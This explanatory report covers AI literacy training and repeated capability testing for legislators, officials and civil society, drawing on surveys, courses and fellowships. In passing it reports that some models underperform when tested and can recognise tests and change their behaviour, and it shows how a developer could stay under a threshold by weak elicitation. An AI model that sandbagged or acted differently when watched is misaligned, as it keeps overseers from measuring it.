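# Education and continuous capability assessment in AI governance: policymakers, industry leaders and civil society

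## Why does governing AI depend on expertise and up-to-date measurement?

AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Legislators, civil servants, regulators and company boards do most of the governing, and civil society groups put pressure on them from outside. Few of these people have trained an AI model. A small number of companies build most of the systems being governed, and those companies learn what a new system can do before anyone else.

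One remedy is education in AI literacy, which means knowing enough about AI's workings, abilities and failures to make sound decisions in one's own role. A health minister doesn't need to write training code, but she should know that a model with excellent scores on medical tests can still give patients unsafe answers. The other remedy is continuous capability assessment, which means testing what AI systems can do and repeating the tests as new models appear.

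An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, safeguards or behaviour. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. Once the leading models all score near the top, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Technology assessment is broader than testing. Experts analyse a technology's effects for a legislature or government, and usually deliver a report rather than a score.

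### What developers know and governments do not

AI developers know much more about their models than the people who must oversee them, a problem called information asymmetry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as security and the protection of intellectual property, but withholding information can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work to check it, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public.

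Those internal systems are the hardest case. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how a company uses them. A legal power to demand information helps only if the regulator already knows whom to ask. Laws in California and New York require large developers to submit quarterly confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use. These summaries help somewhat, but the developer still does the assessing. A company may also announce a model and keep it from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos in spring 2026.

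Governments face the same problem when they buy AI. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which looks at what vendors tell public buyers, lists corporate secrecy and limited access to technical expertise among the obstacles. The buyers also had no part in designing the systems. These difficulties can arise without bad faith. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that developers are better placed than organisations further down the supply chain to judge what their systems can do.

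Rapid AI development makes these problems worse because outsiders' knowledge soon becomes outdated. If an independent group needs six months to work out what a model can do, and the developer releases a successor every six months, the group will always be one model behind, however good its work. Legislation is even slower. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

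Briefings on AI go out of date quickly. Figures reported in February 2026 showed that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rules go out of date too. Several governance schemes use the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need extra care. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a threshold on training compute does not measure.

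Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. They may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but harm may occur while they wait for conclusive data. Better measurement shortens that wait but does not remove the dilemma.

### The proposal of 2021

People in the field had worried for some time about whether policymakers had accurate data about AI. Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI* records a workshop on this question, and its discouraging message was that it was still hard to know what was going on. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, was one of the people interviewed. In August 2021, he and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge published the first full statement of the idea that governments should measure AI themselves.

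In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) note that facial recognition, doctored video and biased software all reached the public before governments had any means of scrutinising them. Researchers had been working on the underlying techniques for well over a decade, mostly in the open, so anyone who tracked the research could have seen these uses coming. Governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. For AI, they mostly convened experts when something went wrong, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too ad hoc and too slow.

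Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system does a task and whether it does it equally well for everyone. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to detect change. For example, a single measurement might establish that AI can help to attack computer networks, while repeated measurements could reveal that attack is advancing much faster than defence, which is the finding a government could act on.

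Whittlestone and Clark's main worked example is facial recognition. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that they performed unevenly across gender and skin type. IBM responded by updating its system. The following year NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities, supported by some 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Each audit covered a single point in time, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results. They also wanted tracking of progress in AI research, through publications and benchmarks, and assessments of how mature the technology was in fields that matter to policy.

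Measuring AI systems could help governments check whether deployed systems obey the law, get early warning of risks and direct research money better. Less obviously, a government that did the work in-house would acquire staff who understand the technology and can advise the rest of the administration. It would also keep the people doing the measuring close to the policymakers who need the results. Outside contractors could still do much of the technical work, provided that government set the objectives and kept the core infrastructure.

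Without such a scheme, they predicted, the information gap would widen, deployments would catch policymakers off guard, and the result would be "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also expected private companies to fund their own measurement to serve narrow commercial interests. Clark had by then moved to Anthropic, a company that any such scheme would measure. The paper offers an argument and a set of pilot projects, but no evidence yet that measurement leads to better decisions. They thought the most likely failure was that a government would set up a measurement body that never quite connected to the people making policy.

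Under the 2021 proposal, governments would need no privileged access to companies, only what an ordinary customer could see. That was a reasonable limit for commercial face recognition at the time, but it is a poor fit now that the most capable systems may have no outside customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) also compared AI with other closely monitored sectors, and governments have since founded public testing institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. More recent proposals would require much more from developers. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. It argues that otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew that it existed. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that governments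 have to build the capacity to engage with these systems, and developers have to provide a way for them to do so.

### From test to decision

A test result changes nothing until somebody uses it. First, somebody tests a system and explains the result in terms that a non-specialist can work with, though the tester and the explainer may be different people. Then a person with the authority to act, and enough judgement to notice what the explanation leaves out, makes a decision. Finally, somebody measures again to see what the decision changed and whether the technology has changed since. Bengio and colleagues use a similar process, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, to describe how a society can build resilience to AI.

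In a hypothetical case, an energy regulator must decide whether to cut the time power companies have to repair known security flaws from thirty days to three. The right choice depends largely on whether an AI model can break into a typical company's network without human help.

Suppose the officials have taken a good course and understand what this kind of test can establish, but their data is old. The latest result on file is for a model released a year earlier, which failed to break into a simulated network in all 100 runs. They read the result correctly and keep the thirty days. Nobody has told them that a newer model gets in on 30 runs out of 100.

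If the regulator received the new result on the day the testers finished, but its officials had no training, they would see a 30% success rate, conclude that the model fails most of the time, and still keep the thirty days. But an attacker can try again after a failure, so a 70% failure rate is less reassuring than it would be damning in a tool that an employee relies on. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An official who could interpret the figure would have asked about repeated attempts. They would also have asked whether anyone was defending the simulated network, because a real company might have noticed the earlier attempts.

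So the regulator can reach the same bad rule whether or not its officials are well taught. A three-day deadline wouldn't be enough either, because someone would have to check whether the companies met it and test the next model against the repaired network.

Real evaluation results are hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation gap, in which benchmark performance does not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, and some models underperform when tested. *The Closing Window*, which calls for governments to track capabilities closely, acknowledges that benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter and that work on threat models (accounts of how a capability would lead to harm) is at an early stage.

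Openness alone will not fix information asymmetry, because disclosure helps only an overseer who can process what the developer discloses. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model protected as a trade secret, and any reviewer with statistical training could judge it if the vendor had to disclose it. With a frontier model, an overseer might receive full disclosure and still be unable to predict what the model will do, partly because recent models can often recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. Rost was the only person rating the six governance arrangements in the study and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The sample cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from the effect of weaker institutions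 around them. But the need for overseers who can process disclosures hardly depends on those six cases.

### Can officials leave it to the experts?

A legislator could fairly argue that she votes on drug safety without being a pharmacologist and can do the same for AI. Administrative law supports her argument. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) observes that the US Congress could not do the work of the agencies it relies on without rebuilding itself completely and undermining its purpose as a representative body. Modern government relies on other people's competence. On this view, public money should go to good advisers, and a course for legislators is a luxury.

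Relying on experts seems reasonable where they agree and have nothing to gain, but AI experts often disagree. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate. Many of the people who know frontier models best also work for the companies that sell them. Government officials have to choose whom to believe, and *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that a government cannot shift its public responsibility onto vendors or technical subcontractors. Officials also bring their own assumptions to the choice. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, Holland Michel (2023) lists beliefs that have become entrenched in AI policy without supporting evidence, such as that more data means better AI, or that AI development is a race. An official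 who holds these beliefs will find some experts more persuasive than others for no good reason.

Philosophers have worked on the general problem. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice could be justified in trusting one expert over a rival, and finds five kinds of evidence:

- how each expert's arguments fare against the other's
- how many other experts agree
- what those who assess experts think of them, including their credentials
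- what interests or biases they have
- how often they have been right before

Several of these are less help than they look. Numbers count only if the experts reached their views with some independence. Say that expert X asserts a claim H, and a second expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false).

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert might have caught the first one's mistake. Ten advisers who all took their view from one laboratory's report should count as one. Outsiders can more easily see experts' interests, which also matter. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

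Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them, because time lets ordinary people check claims that only experts could assess at first. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether the prediction was right. Regular measurement of AI gives even officials who know little about it a way to make this kind of check. If one adviser said in January that no model would pass a certain test by summer and another said that one would, an official can use the results published in July to help judge both advisers.

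Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can use such criteria where they most need them. A well-prepared debater will outshine a real expert who is not skilled at debate. Judging whether a consensus is suitably independent requires knowing how much scientists in that field should rely on one another, which takes expertise in the field. He argues that people instead extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which works only if their original trust was well placed.

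This weakens the case for pure deference, but also the case for short courses, since an official with three days of training may simply feel surer of a bad choice. Levy allows in a footnote that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree about, but he does not say how much less. Rost borrows the term "interactional expertise" from the sociologists Collins and Evans for the kind of knowledge that lets a regulator hold a credible conversation with developers without building systems. That is a plausible target for some officials, though Rost suspects it will start to fall short as the systems grow more capable.

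Not every policymaker needs to be able to judge between two AI laboratories. A minister who cannot may still have good grounds to trust a civil servant who can and who is paid by neither laboratory. This is a strong reason for governments to set up the in-house teams that Whittlestone and Clark proposed. The minister would then only need to know when to consult them.

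## What do decision-makers need to know about AI, and how much do they know?

A minister who only has to know when to consult an expert needs much less training than the civil servant she consults. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, applies the same idea to legislatures. Its *Training for data literacy and AI literacy* has separate outlines for members of parliament, parliamentary managers and technical staff.

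Members of parliament oversee the AI that parliament uses and make laws about AI used elsewhere. Their training outline covers the basics of AI, its risks and ethical problems, and their parliament's own AI policy if it has one. Managers decide which tools parliament adopts, so their outline adds a session on the limitations of AI, especially generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Technical staff build or buy the systems and study them in much more depth, learning about types of machine learning and common algorithms before practising on real parliamentary problems. A parliament that mostly uses chatbots could concentrate instead on false answers, bias and prompts written to make a system behave in unintended ways.

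Government departments divide AI training in much the same way. According to *Building an AI-ready public workforce* (2026), more and more institutions teach basic skills to all employees, strategic knowledge to leaders and technical skills to digital and data professionals. British officials told a panel in April that civil servants need a broad understanding of AI but don't all need to become technical experts (Horton, 2026, *Civil servants need AI confidence, not just coding skills, say government leaders*).

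The IPU's outline for members mostly covers how parliament might use AI and has no session on reading a test result, so it is less useful for making laws about AI. Hopsø and Svanæs, two researchers in Norway, came closer to what lawmaking requires. For *The Design and Evaluation of a Hands-on AI Literacy Workshop for Politicians*, they asked five AI experts what lawmakers must understand to make informed decisions about AI governance, and turned the answers into 22 learning outcomes. The outcomes they describe include the principles behind machine learning, the effect of data on accuracy and fairness, and the difficulty of explaining what a neural network does, but not how to check a developer's claim about its own model.

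### Judging a bill with a capability threshold

Some bills impose duties on a developer once its model can do a particular thing. Suppose a bill requires extra safeguards for any model that could give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the bill defines it as solving at least half of the 40 written laboratory problems on a test.

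A legislator first needs to notice that the bill now contains two different ideas, how well a model solves written problems and how much it helps an amateur. A model might solve the problems and still be little use to an amateur doing laboratory work. The bill is about the help that the model adds, and an amateur might solve some of the problems with just a search engine. So she should ask what people score without the model, and whether anyone has watched untrained people attempt practical work with it.

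She should also ask who runs the test and under what conditions. The same model might solve 15 problems with one attempt and no tools, and 25 when it can search the scientific literature and check its own work. Bringing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. If the bill doesn't specify the conditions, the developer can choose them, and a developer that wants to stay under the threshold has little reason to do elicitation well.

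Luck matters too. Take a model whose true success rate is 55%, which puts it above the line. If each problem is an independent try, the model will still solve fewer than 20 of the 40 about one time in five. A developer that may run the test three times and submit the lowest score then has roughly an even chance of escaping the duties:

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51

A legislator has to know that a score near a threshold is uncertain and ask an adviser how uncertain, but she doesn't have to do the calculation herself. The bill could then require more test problems, or set a lower threshold to leave a margin for error.

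She should ask what happens to the test after the bill passes. Once new models all solve nearly every problem in it, somebody will need the power to replace the test without a new act of parliament. She should also check when the duties begin, because duties that begin at public release will not cover a model that the company uses only internally.

None of these questions requires her to know how a neural network learns. The agency official who chooses the 40 problems needs to know much more, including enough biology to tell a hard problem from an obscure one. A director of the company needs to know how close its next model is to the threshold and who measured this. A campaigner who wants a stricter bill needs to be able to tell a developer's claim from a result somebody else has reproduced.

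Idaho's legislature faced a simpler version of this problem in 2019, when it considered a bill on programs that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). The original text required proof that such a program was free of bias. Legislators and witnesses disagreed about whether the programs were biased and whether it was feasible to validate them. The sponsor dropped the requirement, and the legislature unanimously passed a version that opened the programs' documentation to the public and left testing for bias to anyone who wanted to do it. The executive director of the American Bail Coalition, who supported the bill, had told the committee to let academics look for bias.

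### What legislators say they know

Survey researchers have mostly asked legislators and officials to rate their own knowledge of AI, which is a poor substitute for testing it. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) compares the two methods on teachers. The teachers rated themselves on 15 statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and answered 25 test questions set in realistic teaching situations. Their self-ratings did not match their test results. There is no obvious reason to expect legislators to judge their own knowledge more accurately than teachers do.

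The survey of US state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues is of limited use for judging how much legislators know about AI. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The questionnaire included items on prior knowledge of AI, but the article focuses on partisanship and opinions. It reports that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% supported managing it carefully, but legislators could hold both opinions without knowing anything about AI. The answers also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

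In the same survey, Republican legislators were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. Both parties were open to outside expertise, however, and on average ranked academics and think tanks second among seven groups worth listening to on AI's ethical and social implications.

More recently, on 2 March 2026, the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll asked members of the Ohio General Assembly six questions about AI, and 40 of the 132 members replied anonymously. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*, most respondents used AI in their legislative work. 38% were undecided about whether government should use AI more, and 39% about students using it for schoolwork.

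The party figures from Ohio look more precise than they are. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation, 7% wanted state regulation and 20% were undecided, which fits a group of 15 people, with one person making up the 7%. The Republican figures (28% federal, 40% state, 24% undecided and 8% against any regulation) fit a group of 25. Being undecided also does not show a lack of knowledge. The 40 members were not asked factual questions, and a well-informed member could easily be unsure whether the state or federal government should regulate AI.

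Older surveys asked about understanding. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll, only 23% of British MPs felt that they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Just 6% of the 108 MPs surveyed thought that existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The July 2024 general election has since replaced about half of the House of Commons. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) combines surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which 54% of local officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, but 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

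Self-ratings like these are still useful, because an official who feels unprepared has good reason to ask for a briefing, whatever she would score on a test. The ratings are much weaker evidence about people who feel confident, who may not ask for a briefing even if they need one.

### What civil servants say they know

Surveys of civil servants are larger, but they have the same weakness. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs surveyed more than 8,000 public officials. Poland Insight's *Artificial Intelligence Training Urgently Needed in Poland’s Public Administration, Experts Say* reports that about 84% rated their knowledge of AI as basic or intermediate and 3% as advanced. The 84% groups officials with intermediate knowledge, who might be able to question a supplier, with those with basic knowledge, who probably could not.

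Apolitical (2026), a company that runs a learning platform for governments, reports that 5,000 public servants from 26 countries completed its AI Readiness Check in 2025. GovInsider's *Apolitical develops AI self-assessment tool for public officers in diverse roles* describes the check as a self-assessment. It is part of an online campus about AI for public officers, so the people who complete it are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

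Other surveys measure use, which is easier to ask about. For the Google-sponsored Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Euronews (2026) reports that 74% used AI and 80% felt empowered by it, but only 18% thought their governments were using it very effectively. A survey by Oliver Giesecke of the Hoover Institution found adoption at an earlier stage, with a quarter of civil servants using generative AI for work and about one in six using it at least weekly. Civil servants who feel empowered by a chatbot may write memos faster, but the 80% figure doesn't measure whether they would spot a false statement in one.

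A proper test would not be hard to design, though persuading elected members to take one they could fail may be harder. The IPU already advises parliaments to start by assessing training needs, and they could do so with questions that have right answers. An assessor could show officials a benchmark score and ask which of four conclusions it supports, or give them two reports on the same model and ask why the scores differ. The work on teachers shows that realistic, scenario-based questions are practical.

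### Which AI tools can Congress use?

Legislators' knowledge of AI is separate from their access to AI tools. The US House and Senate have different rules on what their members can try, and neither chamber publishes its rules in full.

House staff may use Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The House adopted its AI policy in September 2024. In summer 2025 it bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and by August 2026 staff were using about half of them.

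The Senate moved more slowly. In 2023 it allowed three chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In October 2025 it created two tiers of approval, one for non-sensitive data and one for official Senate data. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT became the first tools approved for official Senate data in March 2026, as FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports. Each employee can have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, and Copilot comes with the Microsoft software the Senate already uses. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, complained to FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the criteria for approval.

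These are all chatbots, but much of the current argument about AI safety concerns agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent might open files, write and run a program, and correct its own mistakes before reporting back. NPR reported on 23 September 2026 that Senate offices are not authorised to use any of the more advanced tools at the centre of talks on regulation (McDaniel, 2026, *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*). On the same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

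Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, names Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code among the excluded tools. Chen describes such tools as explicitly barred in one place and as unauthorised or still under evaluation in another. The second description fits NPR's report better. The Senate's caution is sensible because an agent that can read a senator's email and shared folders can also leak or damage them.

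Congress's official rules on AI are a poor guide to how lawmakers and staff use it. An August 2026 Washington Post investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, drew on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. Most of the staff said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name a colleague whom either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. One aide had loaded years of text messages into a personal Claude account to build a database of reporters. Another used Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. A House subcommittee used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write the questions. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted a summary of a defence amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded".

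Some offices set stricter rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff must take AI training and may not use a chatbot to produce finished speeches, and her office carries out unannounced checks. Informal use seems to be normal in other legislatures too. Officials from 23 parliaments who met in Rome in May 2026 to compare their experience said that AI use was often informal and undeclared, and that some members and staff relied on tools their parliaments had not approved. IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) cites preliminary figures in which 88% of parliaments report using AI.

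### Does using AI teach people to regulate it?

Several senators think that using AI helps people understand it. In NOTUS's April 2026 article *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, Senator Sanders said that nobody can understand the subject without getting a sense of the technology. Senator Mark Kelly tried to build his own applications with Claude, partly to learn what it could do. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, says that lawmakers often write rules for technology they have never used.

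Using a chatbot corrects some misconceptions about AI. People who think it can only repeat stock phrases will learn otherwise in ten minutes, and those who trust it completely will probably catch it in an error within a week. Senator Brian Schatz has concluded that AI is wrong more often than people are.

Other lessons are less reliable. Senator Angus King looked up wind and solar capacity on Claude during a hearing with the energy secretary. He told NOTUS that users have to be careful with its analysis but that it is very useful for data. Yet congressional staff told the Post that chatbots sometimes invent bills, which is an error in data, not analysis. King may have been lucky with his questions, or he may not have checked the answers. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives, when he can't look up the sources. He compares it to talking to an expert but admits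 that he can't tell whether it is fully correct. A novice is no better able to judge a chatbot's answers than a human adviser's.

People can also use AI for a long time without learning how it works. Hopsø and Svanæs interviewed five people aged 18 to 27 who had no background in computing. All five knew that developers train AI models, but only one could give any details. Most thought that a system built to drive a car would also be good with language. One described ChatGPT as very kind, apparently without considering that its developers had designed it to seem so. The researchers then ran a three-hour workshop for three politicians aged 15 to 17, who trained a small model to recognise shapes. One said he had seen how the examples he gave the model changed its output, which he would not have seen by chatting to a finished product. Three teenagers are too few to show that the method works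 for members of parliament.

The version of a product that an official sees can also mislead. The House's Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians. A staff member who knows only that version might think AI companies have solved the problem of political manipulation. Meanwhile, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading out his old tweets.

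Personal use is least informative about rare failures. Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. An official who has 20 conversations a day for 200 working days will have 4,000 in total, with about a 4% chance of seeing even one dangerous answer. At the same rate, a product that handles a million conversations a day will produce about ten dangerous answers daily. The official also presumably hasn't tried to attack the model, so she won't have seen what it would do for a skilled attacker.

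Outsiders sometimes quickly find problems with an AI system that ordinary use does not reveal. The British MP Mark Sewards launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions. After journalists got it to produce some unusual responses, he added further safeguards, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*.

Hands-on use is still worth arranging, and the Senate's lack of agents is a bigger gap than one would guess from its short list of chatbots. Someone who has only used chatbots may think AI acts only when asked. Watching an agent work on a task for an hour, hit an obstacle and find a way around it would give a legislator a better idea of why people argue about controlling these systems. The Senate could allow this with little risk to its email by running an agent on a separate computer that holds no Senate data.

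## Which programmes teach and advise legislators and officials?

Legislators and officials can already take AI courses, from two-day workshops to several weeks of evening classes. Some have a technical expert on their staff for a year or two, and some can put questions to a permanent advisory office. Courses reach far more people than placed experts do, but a course that ended months ago is not much help to a member who has just learned that she must vote on an AI amendment in two days.

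### Short courses

Most people who take these courses are staff or civil servants, not elected members. But in South Africa, researchers at Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab trained more than 200 members of parliament, according to the university's *SU Policy Innovation Lab helps equip Parliament for AI* (2026). The country's lower house has 400 seats. The researchers covered data, algorithms and digital infrastructure, then the ethics of AI and how other countries regulate it, and discussed how parliament could use AI in its own work.

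The lab wanted to help members oversee the government's use of AI, for example by asking whether citizens can challenge an automated decision or whether a purchase will leave the state dependent on one technology for years. This training would help a member question a minister about a program that screens benefit claims, but it would help less with a developer's claim that its new model is safe to release. The university's announcement doesn't say how long the course lasted, and a single afternoon could not have covered all those topics in much depth.

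Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its members and staff about AI, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026). Of those surveyed, 59% reported understanding the ethical issues, 47% reported understanding the privacy concerns, and 92% asked for continuous training. The assembly then designed separate training for members, administrators and IT staff, and held a two-day workshop with the University of Pretoria and a national training institute. The workshop could not meet the demand for continuous training, so the assembly partly addressed it by appointing enthusiastic members and staff as "digital champions", who try out new tools and explain them to colleagues.

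The Austrian parliament has gone further in making training permanent, though its programme is for staff. Staff had started using AI tools before they received any guidance. A team drawn from every section of the administration now teaches them what AI can and cannot do, what the law requires (including the EU's AI Act) and how to use the tools responsibly. More than two thirds of staff have completed the basic training, and about 15% belong to groups where colleagues keep learning from each other. These groups can share news of changes in the technology without waiting for a new course.

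Christoph Konrath, who heads a research department in the Austrian parliament, thinks outsiders cannot provide this kind of training because they don't understand how parliaments work. He is probably right about parliamentary procedure and handling confidential papers. But it seems less likely that a parliament's own staff can keep up with frontier models without outside help.

Courses for civil servants concentrate even more on using AI. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, ran three training sessions in Egypt between March and May 2026 for more than 90 civil servants from 25 ministries, AI Spectrum India reports. Participants learned how AI could support policy and public services, and how to use it without exposing confidential data. They reported feeling more confident afterwards, although self-ratings are poor evidence of knowledge. The sessions reached fewer than four people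 per ministry on average, so they depended on those people to teach their colleagues.

Latvia's School of Public Administration put its basic AI course online to reach more people. The course has four modules for 1,000 public employees, and one of its aims is to encourage government services to adopt AI, according to the OECD's *E-course for Basic Competence level in AI for Public Administration Employees* (2025).

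Apolitical's Government AI Campus is much larger. It opened in July 2023 and offers free courses in 11 languages. Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus In Action* (2025) counts 100,000 public servants in the first two years, but according to a footnote this includes everyone who visited the site and opened its tools and content. The same page lists 9,000 participants and 4,000 completed assessments. Requiring officials to take the training may raise attendance more than a good website does. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates made it mandatory for its federal workforce of more than 54,000.

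Apolitical also published registration numbers for its online events, which are a fair guide to what civil servants want to learn. An event on using AI tools in government attracted 2,757 registrations, compared with 845 for one on regulating AI and 473 for one on protecting democracy. This preference is reasonable because most civil servants will use AI at work and very few will regulate it. But if training follows this preference, a government could train its entire workforce and still have nobody who can question a developer.

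### Stanford's boot camp for congressional staff

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI, has invited staff from the US House and Senate to California each year since 2022 for a three-day course. *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists fifteen sessions for 10–12 August 2026, nearly all an hour long. On the first day, professors explained data, chips, safety and governance. The next two days covered AI in medicine, schools, robotics, energy, national security and law, and included visits to a robotics centre and a national laboratory. Speakers from industry included Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

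The staff got one hour on agents, at 4 p.m. on the last day. The moderator, Andy Zhang, had previously led development of Cybench, a benchmark of how well AI systems can attack computer networks. No session had testing or evaluation in its title. Staff could finish the programme with a good overview of the subject and several knowledgeable contacts, but no practice in reading test results.

The booklet has biographies of 24 staff members. Earlier classes were similar in size: LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) counted 24 in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. Even if everyone came from a different office, a class of 24 would reach fewer than one in twenty of the 535 voting members' offices each year. But some participants have a lot of influence. Will Burns, an aide to Representative Jay Obernolte, is working on bills for a national AI framework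 that would override state laws. Others work mainly on health or energy and will deal with AI only when it comes up in somebody else's bill.

Staff can also study without leaving Washington. Georgetown University offered classes on Friday evenings from 20 March to 1 May 2026, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*. Seven sessions of two and a half hours would total 17.5 hours, about as much teaching as at Stanford, and students could use each lesson at work the following week. The course is mainly about writing laws that agencies can carry out. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reports that Johns Hopkins met about 50 congressional staff in Washington in July 2024 and that Princeton held sessions that May and June.

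Stanford can revise its programme once a year, which is better than a recorded course that nobody updates. But a staff member who attended in August 2025 and did not return would have missed a year of new models. Elections also remove people who have taken a course. Canada's House of Commons plans to train members and political staff on AI's risks and to include the training in new members' induction. Every parliament that trains its members could do the same fairly cheaply.

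### Experts placed in offices

Fellowships instead place an expert in the office to do its daily work. The nonprofit TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress since 2015, according to Khan in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. TechCongress had 14 fellows in 2025. It hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 (TechCongress, 2025), and 16 arrived in Washington that January.

The fellows' training is almost entirely about Congress, since they are supposed to know their technology already. TechCongress (2026) describes a three-week orientation in which they learned how committees divide up their work, how to write a memo and how to plan a hearing. In February and March they interviewed with offices that wanted a fellow, and 15 of them had placements by April. Orientation and matching can therefore take up close to a quarter of the promised year on Capitol Hill. TechCongress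 aims to divide its fellows equally between Democratic and Republican offices.

Once placed, a fellow reports to a senior staff member, such as the legislative director, according to the TechCongress job notice. Fellows may write the memo a senator reads before a hearing or the questions the senator asks there, a kind of involvement in decisions that none of the courses offers. Past fellows have worked on algorithmic accountability for Senator Ron Wyden and on national data privacy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

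A fellow's usefulness depends on how well their expertise fits the job. The 2026 group included specialists in defence technology, data science, climate resilience and government modernisation, so an office that takes a fellow does not necessarily get someone who has trained or tested an AI model. The range of subjects fellows cover also varies, as two placements listed in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* show. Yalini Prabhakaran works on AI, intellectual property, antitrust and surveillance for the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee. Stephen Duraiswamy, in the office of Representative Matt Van Epps, covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. A small office needs someone to cover all these subjects, but no one can be an expert in all of them.

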